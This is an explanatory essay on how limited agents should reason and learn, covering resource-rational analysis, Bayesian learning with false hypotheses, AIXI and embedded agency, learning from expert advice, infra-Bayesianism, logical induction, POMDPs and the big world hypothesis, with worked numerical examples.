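Metareasoning needs a quick way to estimate the value of a computation, or the regress returns. Russell and Subramanian describe methods that do part of this work in advance, so that a system can finish the estimate quickly while it runs. They add that there is no reason to think such approximations are optimal. Eric Horvitz's page *Bounded optimality* lists a 1990 report he wrote with J. S. Breese on how to divide an agent's time between metareasoning and solving the problem.

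Das notes that most such methods look only one computation ahead, which can make an agent stop too soon. Two computations may together change a choice that neither would change alone, as with the sensor readings in the workshop. An agent that evaluates them one at a time may find each worthless and do neither.

### Resource-rational analysis

Psychologists have used similar ideas to explain how people think. In *Resource-rational analysis* (2020), Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths propose that people make near-optimal use of their limited time and mental resources. A researcher starts with the problem that some mental process solves, assumes a set of mental operations and the time and resources each one uses, and works out which strategy best balances accuracy against the use of those resources. The researcher then compares this strategy with what people do and revises the assumptions if the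 two don't match.

One application is to anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to their starting point. Someone who doesn't remember when George Washington became president might start from 1776, the year of the Declaration of Independence, and adjust upwards. People who do this often stop adjusting too early.

Stopping early can be reasonable if each adjustment takes effort. Suppose a person's first guess is off by 16 and each adjustment halves the remaining error. The person loses one point for each unit of error left at the end and 1.5 points for each adjustment. The first adjustment reduces the error penalty by 8 points, the second by 4, the third by 2 and the fourth by 1, so the person should make three and accept an error of 2, still in the direction of the starting point. If the person loses 3 points for each adjustment, they should make only two and accept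 an error of 4. If the penalty for errors doubles and the loss for each adjustment stays at 1.5 points, they should make four.

Lieder, Griffiths, Quentin Huys and Noah Goodman tested this prediction in *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment* (2018). Their estimation task controlled what participants knew, and they varied the penalties for time and for errors independently. Participants could spend as much time on each estimate as they liked. In one experiment participants came up with their own starting points, and in another the researchers provided them. In both, people adjusted less when the penalty for time was higher and more when the penalty for errors was higher.

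This is evidence against the idea that anchoring is a flaw that incentives can't change. It is weaker evidence that people adjust by the optimal amount, because any theory in which people try harder when errors matter more would predict changes in the same direction.

The main objection to resource-rational analysis is that a researcher can make almost any behaviour look optimal by choosing suitable costs. In the example with an initial error of 16, stopping after one adjustment is optimal if each adjustment costs between 4 and 8 points, and stopping after three is optimal if each costs between 1 and 2. The same problem arises in rational inattention, where a flexible cost function can fit a wide range of choices. Researchers have even more freedom when they choose the environment. Das suggests that people's departures from decision theory might be optimal for a brain that has to handle many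 other tasks, and no single experiment could refute that.

The best reply is to estimate the costs in one situation and use them to predict behaviour in another. Someone who stops after three adjustments must have a cost between 1 and 2 points. If the penalty for errors then doubles, the model predicts exactly four adjustments, and any other number would count against it. The anchoring experiments partly follow this approach, because the researchers set the cost of time instead of inferring it from the answers. They didn't set the mental effort of an adjustment, however, so they could still fit that part of the cost afterwards. A researcher who revises the assumed costs after a failed prediction needs new data to test the revision.

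Rubinstein (2018), in *Modeling Bounded Rationality in Economic Theory*, answers a related complaint that models of bounded rationality are more arbitrary than standard ones. He replies that all models make very special assumptions, that full rationality is one such assumption, and that without strong assumptions there would be no conclusions. This is a fair defence of making assumptions, but it doesn't justify changing them until the model fits.

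### Do limits change what is rational, or only excuse failure?

Suppose a woman has thousands of beliefs, and it would take her a week to discover that two of them contradict each other. Many philosophers would say that her beliefs are irrational but that she isn't to blame. Others would say that she has done nothing irrational, because spending a week looking for the contradiction would have been a waste of time. Both sides can agree that she shouldn't spend the week looking, but they disagree about whether rationality required her beliefs to be consistent.

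The second group often appeals to the principle that "ought implies can". If nobody can check all their beliefs for consistency, nobody is obligated to. Defenders of ideal norms can reply that a standard can be used to evaluate people without implying that they ought to meet it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that young children are not excellent runners. They can't run any faster, and judging them this way doesn't imply that they ought to. Likewise, we can use an ideal of perfect consistency to rank a careful adult above a young child who checks almost nothing, although neither could ever reach it.

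Defenders also compare ideal agents to physical models that leave out friction. The encyclopedia questions this comparison because physicists add friction later and regard the new model as more accurate, while many philosophers treat their conclusions about ideal agents as final. Imitating an ideal agent one step at a time can also be a mistake. The chess program that always finds the best move chooses moves more like an ideal agent than an ordinary program does, but it loses every game on time.

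Thorstad (2023) argues in *Why bounded rationality (in epistemology)?* that limits matter to thinking for the same reasons they matter to physical action. Nobody is required to lift a five-ton boulder, and it may be irrational to walk from Oxford to London instead of taking the train, even for someone who could walk that far. Philosophers don't usually propose a separate kind of rational action for people with unlimited strength, and Thorstad is inclined to think they shouldn't propose a separate kind of rational thought for people with unlimited minds. But he leaves open the milder view that ideal and bounded rationality are two compatible ways of assessing the same person.

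His main proposal is to pay more attention to norms of inquiry, which concern how people should investigate and reason. He takes an example from the philosopher Abelard Podgorski about how long someone may take to change their mind after receiving new evidence. Many theories of rational belief allow no delay. They could be changed to allow one, but setting its length would first require working out how the person should think about the evidence and how long that takes.

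Someone can follow the norms of inquiry perfectly and still hold beliefs that violate the laws of probability. Thorstad distinguishes two ways to describe this. On the first, a belief is rational if it results from rational inquiry, so the traditional norms are false. On the second, the belief may still be irrational, but saying only that is misleading, because the person could have avoided it only by wasting effort. In the paper, Thorstad adopts the second, weaker view, which still allows ideal norms as standards for beliefs.

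Bounded optimality similarly combines the two kinds of norm. It ranks programs by their expected utility, the traditional ideal, but includes only programs that the machine can run. The ideal is therefore still useful for measuring how well a limited agent does, even when it would be poor advice for the agent.

The philosopher Jennifer Carr objects that bounded norms depend on an arbitrary choice of which limits to allow for. A small memory seems to lower the standard for someone's reasoning, while a tendency to overestimate one's own driving doesn't. Yet both are limits of human minds, and she finds no principled way to separate them. Thorstad answers that the norms should allow only for the mind's fixed architecture, such as the capacity of working memory. The strategies and beliefs that people form within that architecture remain open to criticism, because it also allows better ones.

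This sorts most of Carr's cases plausibly, but it fits less well with "ought implies can". Thorstad argues that architecture counts because people can't change it at the moment of choice, but they can't change much of what they have learned at that moment either. Someone who has never studied probability could learn Bayes' rule, but can't use it to interpret a medical test this afternoon. If "can" means what a person is able to do now, Thorstad's line allows for too few limits. If it means what their brain could learn to do, we also have to specify how much time and teaching to assume.

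## How can an agent reason when the truth is not among its hypotheses?

An agent with time to finish every calculation could still go wrong if all its hypotheses were false. The operator in the workshop considers only two, that the machine is sound and that it is faulty, but a real machine can also be slightly worn or work well until the afternoon heat. Appel and Kosoy (2025) point out in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* that any family of hypotheses that included an exact description of physical law would be too large to work with, because the physical world is computationally far more complex than any agent in it. The hypotheses an agent can use are therefore simplifications, and realizability, the assumption that one of them is exactly true, rarely holds outside games and simulations.

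### Small worlds and the grand world

Savage knew that his theory of choice relied on simplified descriptions, which he called small worlds. He contrasted them with the grand world, which leaves nothing out. In his example of a cook deciding whether to use a sixth egg, the small world has two states, one where the egg is good and one where it is rotten, and leaves out whether the bowl is cracked.

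In *Rational Decisions in Large Worlds*, the economist Ken Binmore (2007) defines small and large worlds with two proverbs that Savage used to explain the difference. In a small world, it is always feasible to "look before you leap". In a large world, a person can't cross some bridges before coming to them. This distinction concerns foresight, whereas Leung's use of "small world" concerns memory. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* contrasts a manufacturer who wants the can design that uses the least tin, a small-world problem, with one who designs a flight control system for conditions that nobody can fully list.

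Savage said it would be "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply his theory outside small worlds. Binmore (2017) argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage was right and that most economists have forgotten his warning. Savage's axioms require only that a person's choices be consistent with one another, so a roulette player who feels lucky can satisfy all of them while misjudging the odds of every number on the wheel.

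Binmore thinks consistency matters because of how a careful person, whom he calls Alice, would arrive at her probabilities. She imagines every course that events might take and asks what she would believe after each. Her first answers will probably conflict, so she adjusts them until they are consistent. She can then recover all of them from a single set of starting probabilities using Bayes' rule, which just saves her from remembering each answer separately.

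With only 20 yes-or-no observations to come, Alice would have to consider over a million possible sequences of events. In a large world she can't list them all, so something she never considered may happen, as it did to many bankers in 2007 and 2008. When she thinks it through for the first time, she may reasonably change her mind about which of two possibilities she had already considered is more likely, even though Bayes' rule doesn't allow this when the event rules out no part of either.

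Binmore shows that Savage's justification for Bayes' rule doesn't extend to large worlds, but not that the rule gives bad results there. He doesn't object to statisticians using starting probabilities that have worked well on similar problems.

### What Bayes' rule does with false hypotheses

Suppose an agent watches someone flip a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the chance of heads is 0.3 and that it is 0.6. It starts by giving them equal probability. Heads is twice as likely under the second hypothesis (0.6 / 0.3), and tails is 4/7 as likely (0.4 / 0.7). One head and one tail together therefore multiply the odds in favour of 0.6 by 8/7. After 1,000 flips with 500 heads, the odds are (8/7)^500, or about 2^96 to 1. The agent is nearly certain that the chance of heads is 0.6, even though the coin is fair, and more flips will usually make it more certain.

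The agent favours 0.6 because it predicts the flips better. A forecaster who gives heads a 60% chance has an average log loss of 1.029 bits per flip, and one who gives it 30% has 1.126. The difference of about 0.096 bits per flip adds up to the 96 bits after 1,000 flips.

In general, the agent's belief gathers around the hypotheses with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth. This divergence is the extra log loss from forecasting with a hypothesis instead of the truth. In *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, Berk (1966) proved that, under certain conditions, the belief ends up confined to a particular set of one or more hypotheses. In *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved the divergence result for very large families of hypotheses and worked out how fast the belief concentrates.

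When two false hypotheses are equally close to the truth, an agent's belief may never settle, as Berk showed with an example. The same happens to an agent that watches flips of a fair coin but considers only 0.4 and 0.6 as the probability of heads. Each head multiplies the odds for 0.6 by 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. After 1,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails often differ by 30, which gives odds of about 190,000 to 1 for one of the hypotheses. But heads and tails keep overtaking each other, so the agent will become almost certain of 0.6, then of 0.4, then of 0.6 again, without end. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) notes that if the agent's acts also affect what it observes, its behaviour may never settle either.

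A false hypothesis can still be useful. An agent that gives heads a probability of 0.6 when the coin is fair loses, on average, only 0.029 bits per flip more than someone who knows the coin is fair. It also chooses correctly whenever its error doesn't change which act is best. For example, a ticket that pays $1 on heads is a good buy at 40 cents whether the chance of heads is 0.5 or 0.6.

When the ticket costs 55 cents, the agent buys it each time, expecting to gain 5 cents, but loses 5 cents on average. The hypothesis it rejected predicts worse overall but would have led to the better choice, which is to refuse the ticket. This can happen because log loss measures how well a hypothesis predicts everything the agent observes, while the agent's choices may depend on only one part of that.

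The agent can't detect this from its near-certainty, because Bayes' rule only compares hypotheses with one another. It also has to check its favourite hypothesis directly against the data. If the chance of heads were 0.6, the probability of 500 or fewer heads in 1,000 flips would be about one in ten billion. The agent can infer from such a result that it needs a new hypothesis, though not which one.

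### Including every computable hypothesis

If the agent had started with a one-in-a-million probability that the coin was fair, it would typically come to favour that hypothesis after about 680 flips. So it seems sensible to give every hypothesis some probability. Solomonoff induction does this for every hypothesis that a computer program can express.

Solomonoff's prior starts with a universal computer, one that can run any program, and feeds it a program chosen by coin flips. A particular program of ℓ bits comes up with probability 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs get more weight. A 10-bit program gets a starting weight of about one in a thousand, and a 20-bit program about one in a million. Programs can use further coin flips as they run, so they can also express hypotheses in which outcomes are random.

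Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, explain the guarantee by comparing hypotheses to experts whom the agent trusts in proportion to their probability. If an expert starts with probability π, the agent's total log loss can exceed that expert's by at most −log₂ π bits, because the agent gives any sequence of observations at least π times the probability the expert gives it. A predictor that takes 10,000 bits to write down can therefore beat Solomonoff induction by at most 10,000 bits in total, or an average of 0.01 bits per prediction over a million predictions. This bound holds even if no program describes the world correctly.

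AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed, turns this predictor into an agent. It considers every program that could have produced its observations and rewards so far, given its past acts, and weights each by 2^(−ℓ). It then takes the act with the highest expected total reward up to some future date, assuming that it will also choose the best act at every later step.

The guarantee for predictions doesn't extend to AIXI's actions. Demski and Garrabrant report that the known results about how well it acts all assume that the true environment is among its hypotheses. Without that assumption, they say, nobody knows whether it acts well. One difficulty is that an agent sees only the results of the action it took, so it can't score the alternatives as a forecaster can score rival forecasts after each outcome.

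No computer can run either method exactly. To weight a program, the agent has to know whether the program will produce the next observation or run forever without doing so, and Alan Turing proved that no program can answer such questions in every case. A practical version has to limit the length and running time of the programs it considers, so the truth may again be missing from its hypotheses. AIXI also isn't among its own hypotheses, since these are all computable and AIXI isn't, so when two AIXI agents meet, neither can consider the true hypothesis about the other.

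### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant call AIXI "dualistic" because it is outside its environment, like someone playing a video game. A real agent is embedded, meaning it is part of its environment and made of the same material. An exact model of the world would have to include the agent, and therefore the model itself, so the agent would have to hold a detailed copy of itself along with everything else. The premise that the world is always bigger than the agent is called the big world hypothesis.

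*Physical limits of inference* (Wolpert, 2007) proves that for any device that observes, predicts or remembers, whatever its size, there is a yes-or-no question about the world that it can't be guaranteed to answer correctly. In the simplest example, a computer asked "Will your answer be no?" is wrong whether it answers yes or no.

Wolpert shows that the question can also concern a later state of the world. Under the laws of physics, all the present states in which the computer's display reads "yes" will evolve into a group of states tomorrow. If we ask the computer whether tomorrow's state will lie outside that group, either answer will be wrong, because the state will be inside if it answers "yes" and outside if it answers "no". Giving the computer more time, more power or even the correct answer in advance wouldn't help. The proof doesn't rely on chaos or quantum mechanics.

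A second computer could still answer the question by reading the first one's display, and Wolpert proves that for any single question, some possible device answers it. He also acknowledges that such limits often don't matter, because people want answers to particular questions, not to all of them.

Wolpert (2024), in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, proves that a universe can contain a complete simulation of itself if a computer could reproduce its behaviour and it contains a computer that can run any program. The simulating computer needs memory that can grow without limit, though, and the simulation falls behind the world it describes, so a person watching it would see their own past. Demski and Garrabrant likewise allow that an agent might know the true laws and starting conditions of its world but be able to work out their consequences only very roughly.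 The agent would then have the truth among its hypotheses without being able to use it to predict.

An agent's knowledge of its own behaviour can also interfere with its choices. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and is already certain that it will take the $5. Taking the $10 then has probability zero, so calculating the expected gain given that choice means dividing zero by zero. Demski and Garrabrant describe a program that searches for proofs about what each choice would bring and, given enough time, takes the $5 because it proves that if it takes the $10, it gets nothing. That statement is true only because the program doesn't take the $10, since in logic any "if" statement with a false premise counts as true.

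Other agents make this harder because they can react to predictions about them. If a construction crew can see a map of the road it is building and is determined to prove the map wrong, no map can be accurate. Rock-paper-scissors players who can predict each other face the same problem unless both choose at random. A reflective oracle is a mathematical device that answers questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. It answers at random where a fixed answer would lead to a contradiction. Agents with access to a reflective oracle can include each other among their hypotheses.

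*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) uses such oracles to adapt AIXI to a world that contains the agent itself. The agent predicts its own actions as well as its observations, so its actions can be evidence of what similar agents will do. In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, it expects the copy to choose as it does, so it cooperates. Under the usual theory, both copies should defect, because neither copy's choice causes the other's.

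This restores realizability for an idealized agent, but it requires unlimited computing power. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) proves that an algorithm can approach a reflective oracle's answers through successive guesses. That is still far from a program an agent could run before a deadline.

### Following the best of several experts

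An agent can aim to do nearly as well as the best method it knows, instead of trying to find the truth. In prediction with expert advice, the agent has N experts, which can be people, programs or fixed rules. Each expert's loss in a round is a number between 0 and 1.

1. The agent gives every expert a weight of 1.
2. In each round it picks an expert at random, with probability proportional to weight, and follows that expert's advice.
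3. It then sees how much each expert lost and multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a small number that sets how fast it learns.

The agent's regret is its expected total loss minus the total loss of the best expert. After T rounds, the regret is at most

(ln N)/η + ηT/8

The agent's total loss can't be much larger than the best expert's. The sum of all the weights shrinks every time the agent expects a loss, but it can't fall below the best expert's weight, and a much larger total loss would push it below that limit.

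With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the best value of η is about 0.061. Both terms then equal about 76, so the regret is at most 152, or about 0.015 per round. After 1,000 rounds, an expert that loses 0.1 more than the best expert in every round has less than 1/400 of the best expert's weight. The guarantee doesn't require any expert to be right about how the world works. It holds for any sequence of losses, including one an opponent picks to mislead the agent, as long as the opponent can't foresee the agent's random picks.

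Bayes' rule is the special case in which the experts are hypotheses, the loss is log loss and η is 1. The agent forecasts with the weighted average of all the hypotheses, and its total extra loss stays below log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits, however many rounds there are. This is why Bayes' rule predicts fairly well even when all the hypotheses are false.

When an agent must choose, it helps to treat ways of acting as the experts. Suppose the agent with the fair coin has two experts, "always buy the 55-cent ticket" and "never buy it". It learns from the money each would have made rather than from the likelihood of heads and tails. Over 1,000 flips, the bound limits its expected loss to about $19, while the Bayesian loses nearly $50 on average. Over 10,000 flips, the bound is about $59 and the Bayesian's average loss is about $500.

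The agent is guaranteed only to do about as well as the best expert, so it can still do badly if all 100 experts are bad. The guarantee also requires the agent to find out what every expert would have lost, including those it didn't follow. If it sees only the result of the advice it took, the standard bound on its extra loss compared with the best expert, for 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, rises from 0.015 to about 0.30 per round.

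A further problem arises when the agent's acts change its situation. A trader who cheats a partner once may lose every later chance to deal honestly with them. The record then shows only how advice to deal honestly performs after the cheating, not what the trader would have earned by following it from the start.

### Planning for a range of probabilities

Another response is to replace a single probability with a range. The economist Frank Knight distinguished risk, where people know the probabilities, from uncertainty, where they have no good basis for assigning any. Under uncertainty, an agent can follow the maximin rule by keeping a set of probability distributions, valuing each act by its expected result under the distribution least favourable to that act, and picking the act with the highest value.

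Suppose the agent watching the coin now allows any chance of heads between 0.3 and 0.6, a range that includes the true chance. In the worst case, the 55-cent ticket on heads is worth 30 cents, so the agent refuses it and avoids the Bayesian's losses. But it also refuses a 45-cent ticket that pays $1 on tails, because that ticket is worth only 40 cents in the worst case, even though it would have earned 5 cents on average.

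Many people show similar caution. In a version of an experiment that Daniel Ellsberg proposed, an urn contains 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in unknown proportion. When people can choose to win a prize if a red ball is drawn or the same prize if a black ball is drawn, they usually choose red, which has a chance of 1/3, over black, which could have any chance from 0 to 2/3. Binmore found very little of this caution in his own experiments, and he suspects that many people in other experiments feared the experimenter was manipulating the draw. If so, maximin may describe how people treat possible opponents better than it describes how they treat ignorance in general.

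Maximin can also lead a player to abandon their own plan. Suppose a player names red or black before a ball is drawn, and wins $1 if the ball is either that colour or white. Maximin favours black, which is certain to win on 20 of the 30 balls, while red may win on only 10. Now someone looks at the ball, reports that it isn't white and asks the player to choose again. The chance of red is now at least 1/3, while the chance of black might be 0, so a player who applies maximin again switches to red.

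Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth, avoids this switch. It adds an offset to each distribution, equal to the value that the distribution assigned to outcomes the agent has now ruled out. If the urn holds w white balls, the offset is w/30. Naming black is worth (20 − w)/30 + w/30, which is 2/3 for every w. Naming red is worth 10/30 + w/30, which is only 1/3 if there are no white balls, so the player sticks with black.

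An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can also leave parts of the world undescribed. Appel and Kosoy give the example of a household robot that can predict furniture fairly well with ordinary probabilities but can only put limits on what people will do. Each hypothesis assigns a set of probability distributions to every act. The actual distribution can be any member of that set at each step, and can depend on what the robot did earlier. A hypothesis is true if the world stays within its limits, so several hypotheses can be true at once.

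Regret here is the difference between the best worst-case reward under a true hypothesis and what the agent earns. For learning over T episodes in an environment with a limited number of states, the regret bound grows roughly as the square root of T, so running four times as many episodes roughly halves the bound on average regret. An earlier bound grew as T^(2/3), so halving the average took eight times as many. If the environment is not hostile, the agent earns at least about as much as the highest reward that any true hypothesis guarantees.

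The agent still needs at least one true hypothesis, though that hypothesis can be much vaguer. The guarantee fails if the hypothesis sets limits that are too narrow, and it holds but is extremely weak if they are very wide. Appel and Kosoy's algorithm is also not computationally efficient, and they leave open whether an efficient one can achieve a similar bound.

In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) present what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian learner. It handles simple repeated choices with a finite number of outcomes. To keep the sets manageable, the program stores only their corners, as one can store a polygon by listing its vertices. It had lower worst-case regret than standard learners in an environment with unknown probabilities. This is encouraging, but an agent that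 plans for the worst case should do well on that measure, and the result doesn't show that the method works in large environments.

### Betting on unproved claims

An agent that is uncertain about mathematics unavoidably lacks a true hypothesis. Demski and Garrabrant explain that, because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no computable set of probabilities can agree with all the consequences of a sufficiently rich mathematical theory. If an agent starts with inconsistent probabilities and applies Bayes' rule to each fact it proves, its beliefs can swing back and forth instead of improving.

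*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) presents an algorithm that avoids this by treating probabilities as prices. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) explains the idea with shares in mathematical claims. A share pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false. An agent that gives a claim a probability of 50% must buy or sell shares in it for 50 cents. The agent is a logical inductor if no trading strategy that a computer can carry out reasonably fast can make unlimited profits from it over time while risking only a limited amount.

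If the agent kept a price of 20 cents on claims that particular remote digits of π are 7, and about a tenth of them turned out to be true, a trader could sell one share of each and gain about 10 cents per share. To prevent unlimited profits, the agent must lower its prices to about 10 cents, unless it finds a better way to predict the digits. It can lower them long before it could compute a given digit. In the limit, its probabilities also become consistent with logic, so a claim never has a higher probability than something it implies.

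The traders resemble the experts in prediction with expert advice, but the guarantee is much weaker for any particular day. It allows a trader to make a million dollars from the agent, as long as the profits eventually stop growing. The agent's prices can therefore be badly wrong for a very long time, and someone who has to bet on a digit today has no assurance about that bet.

### Becoming aware of new possibilities

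None of these methods tells an agent what to believe when it thinks of an entirely new hypothesis. An agent might reserve some probability for "something else", but Bayes' rule can't revise that probability properly, because "something else" doesn't assign a probability to any particular observation.

The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed a rule known as reverse Bayesianism, under which an agent that becomes aware of a new possibility should keep the ratios between its old probabilities. Suppose a doctor gives flu a 60% probability and pneumonia 40%, then hears of a new disease with the same symptoms. If the doctor gives the new disease 20%, flu falls to 48% and pneumonia to 32%, so the ratio remains 3 to 2. The rule doesn't determine how much probability the new disease should get.

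The philosophers Katie Steele and H. Orri Stefánsson argue that this can't be a general requirement of rationality, because a new possibility can be relevant to the old ones. Suppose the doctor thought flu and pneumonia equally likely until a blood test raised flu to 60%. The doctor then realizes for the first time that the laboratory may have swapped two patients' samples. If the chance of a swap is 50%, flu should fall to 55%, halfway back to where it started. The ratio of flu to pneumonia changes from 3:2 to 11:9, although the doctor has learned nothing new about either disease.

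Binmore suggests using ranges of probabilities until the agent has had time to think. Suppose the doctor learns that some pneumonia resists the usual drug. The doctor had given pneumonia a probability of 40% but hadn't divided it between the resistant and ordinary forms, so the resistant form gets a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 40%. The doctor then chooses a treatment using an average of the lower and upper probabilities.

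An ordinary average with equal weights gives 20%. Binmore prefers a geometric mean. With equal weights, this is the square root of the two figures multiplied together. It is zero whenever the lower probability is zero. The doctor would then see no value in a drug that helps only against the resistant form. That seems a poor response to having just learned that this form exists.

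## How should a learning machine be built for a world larger than itself?

AI researchers disagree about whether a machine should learn as much as possible before it starts work or keep learning for as long as it runs. A machine that stops learning needs a fixed model good enough for every situation it will face. Supporters of lifelong learning argue that no machine can hold such a model, because the world is too large.

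### Acting without seeing the whole state

AI's standard description of an agent that can't see the whole state of the world is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It has five parts:

- a set of possible states
- a set of actions
- the probability of each next state, given the current state and the action
- a set of observations, with the probability of each one in each state
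- a reward for each action in each state

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action, not on anything earlier.

The workshop example becomes a POMDP if the machine can wear out. Suppose a sound machine has a 5% chance of becoming faulty each hour, whether or not it runs, and only the sensor can reveal this. After two "sound" readings, the operator believes with probability 0.94 that the machine is sound. Without further readings, this probability falls to 0.89 after one hour, 0.85 after two and 0.81 after three. Running the machine is worthwhile only if the probability is above 0.83, so after three hours the operator should either leave it off or take another reading.

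Suppose a reading costs 5 and has a 68% chance of coming out "sound", which would raise the belief back to 0.94. The average gain from running the machine in the next hour would be 4.5, less than the reading costs. But a "sound" reading would also let the operator run the machine for the two hours after that, raising the average gain to 7.9. The operator has to plan several hours ahead to see that the reading is worthwhile.

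An agent in a POMDP doesn't need its whole history to plan well, because its belief state contains everything in the history that helps predict what comes next. But a belief state can be very large. With 20 machines that can damage one another, it needs a probability for each of about a million combinations of sound and faulty machines. The number of plans grows even faster, since a plan must specify an action after every possible series of observations. With two actions and two possible observations at each step, there are 128 plans for three steps and about 10^308 for ten.

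Exact methods can discard many of these plans without examining them, but that isn't enough for large problems. In 1987 Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved that planning in a POMDP is PSPACE-complete even when the number of steps is limited, so it is very unlikely that any fast method solves every case.

Programs for large problems therefore use approximations. Some plan only for the belief states they are likely to reach, or replace the full list of probabilities with a sample of possible states. Others learn a rule that maps recent observations directly to actions, without computing a belief state, as the arcade-game program did with its last few screen images.

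Such a rule can fail completely when two states look the same. Suppose a robot is in the first of two identical rooms. The left door leads to the second room, where the right door leads out. A wrong door leads back into the same room. A robot that always picks the same door when it sees the same room never gets out. If it picks doors at random, it gets out after four attempts on average. With one bit of memory, it can alternate doors, starting with the left, and get out in two. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) uses a similar example to show why acting at random can help an agent that lacks information.

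### Intelligence as adaptation

A POMDP assumes that someone has already listed the states, actions, observations and probabilities. The computer scientist Pei Wang instead assumes that a system's knowledge and resources are insufficient, and he defines intelligence as the ability of an information-processing system to adapt to its environment under those conditions. Such a system has finite memory and computing power, has to respond in time, and must accept tasks that its designer didn't foresee.

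This definition excludes AIXI, which has unlimited computing power. It also excludes a program that sorts every list perfectly by a method that never changes. A chess program could beat every human player and still have little intelligence in Wang's sense if it never learned from its losses. Many people would find this odd because they judge intelligence by what a system can do rather than how it gained the ability. Wang's definition is still attractive for studying limited agents because it treats their limits as part of the problem that intelligence solves. Bennett (2025), in *What The F*ck Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, compares several definitions of intelligence and also settles on adaptation.

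The working draft *Artificial Agency Program* (Csaky, 2026) shows how a designer might build such limits into an agent's goals. The agent earns a reward when its predictions improve and incurs a penalty for the observations it processes, the computing it does, the memory it maintains and the actions it takes. It therefore has to decide whether to put its next unit of effort into observing, computing or acting.

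Researchers need a claim about the world, not just a definition, to show that machines that keep adapting will do better than machines that don't.

### The big world hypothesis

According to the big world hypothesis, the world is so much more complex than any agent that no agent can learn the best fixed way to behave, and all must rely on approximations. Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton set out the hypothesis in a 2024 paper, *The Big World Hypothesis*. Sutton is a pioneer of reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward.

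Javed and Sutton argue that faster computers won't make the hypothesis obsolete, because the world contains other agents whose capacity also grows. Suppose a thousand agents each have a million bits of memory. To store an exact copy of what all the others remember, one of them would need about a billion bits. If everyone's memory doubles, the agent has two million bits but needs about two billion, so it still has only about a thousandth of the memory it needs.

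This argument is good against exact models of the world but weaker against adequate ones. A driver, for example, can usually predict the traffic without knowing what the other drivers remember. One agent could also grow much faster than the rest.

An agent that has to approximate can still choose where to be accurate. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, Sutton says that an agent should tune its approximation to the part of the world it is in. A traveller whose phone can store only one detailed city map does better by replacing the map in each new city than by keeping a rough map of the whole country. For the same reason, Javed and Sutton conclude that a limited learner should keep adapting instead of settling on one solution. Both have a commercial interest in this conclusion, since they founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously.

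### Tracking in a world that doesn't change

An agent can benefit from continuing to learn even in a world whose rules stay the same. Sutton, Koop and Silver showed this in *On the Role of Tracking in Stationary Environments* (2007) by comparing algorithms that settle on a solution with algorithms that track, meaning they keep adjusting to recent experience.

For example, a robot moves forward, one tile at a time, around a circular corridor with 100 black tiles followed by 100 white ones. Before each step it predicts the colour of the next tile, and it can store only the probability it gives to black. If it must keep one value, the best is 50%, which gives a log loss of 1 bit per tile. If it instead resets the value after every tile, giving 99% to the colour it has just seen, it favours the wrong colour only once every 100 tiles, and its average loss falls to 0.08 bits per tile.

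The corridor never changes, but the robot moves through different parts of it. A robot that also stored its position would do better still. Storing one of 200 positions takes less than 8 bits, and after learning the layout, the robot could predict every tile with certainty. Tracking helps the first robot because it has too little memory for the full solution.

Sutton and colleagues showed that tracking can beat every converging algorithm on a small task they call the Black and White problem. They found the same advantage in the board game Go, using temporal-difference learning, which adjusts each prediction towards the one that follows it. The rules of Go are fixed, but a program too small to evaluate every position well can still adjust its evaluations to the kind of position it currently faces.

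However, we can also describe the corridor robot as a machine that doesn't learn. On this description, it follows the fixed rule "expect the last colour again" and has one bit of memory, and only the contents of that memory change.

Developers normally fix a language model's weights, the adjustable numbers it learned in training, before anyone uses it. The model can still adapt within a conversation, because the text in its context window affects its predictions. When an interviewer pointed out that chat assistants store memories about their users and learn from the conversation, Sutton replied that "their weights never change". That is true of the systems he had in mind, but the corridor example shows that an agent can track its surroundings by updating a memory while everything else stays fixed. Sutton's argument therefore also requires that changing the weights can achieve something that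 a large memory can't.

### Making the hypothesis testable

In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) state two conditions that a simulated environment should meet to represent a big world. They measure an agent's capacity c by the number of bits it retains about its history. Its error is its average extra log loss compared with a forecaster that remembers the whole history and knows how the environment works.

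The first condition is that additional capacity always remains useful. The lowest achievable error has to shrink as 1/c^k, where c is capacity and k is positive, so that each doubling of capacity reduces the error by the same proportion. An agent tracking a single hidden quantity does not meet this condition, because each extra bit of memory divides its avoidable error by four. The table compares the two cases, with error scaled to equal 1 at a capacity of 1 bit.

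| Capacity (bits) | Error that shrinks as 1/c | Error divided by four with each bit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.016 |
| 8 | 0.125 | 0.00006 |

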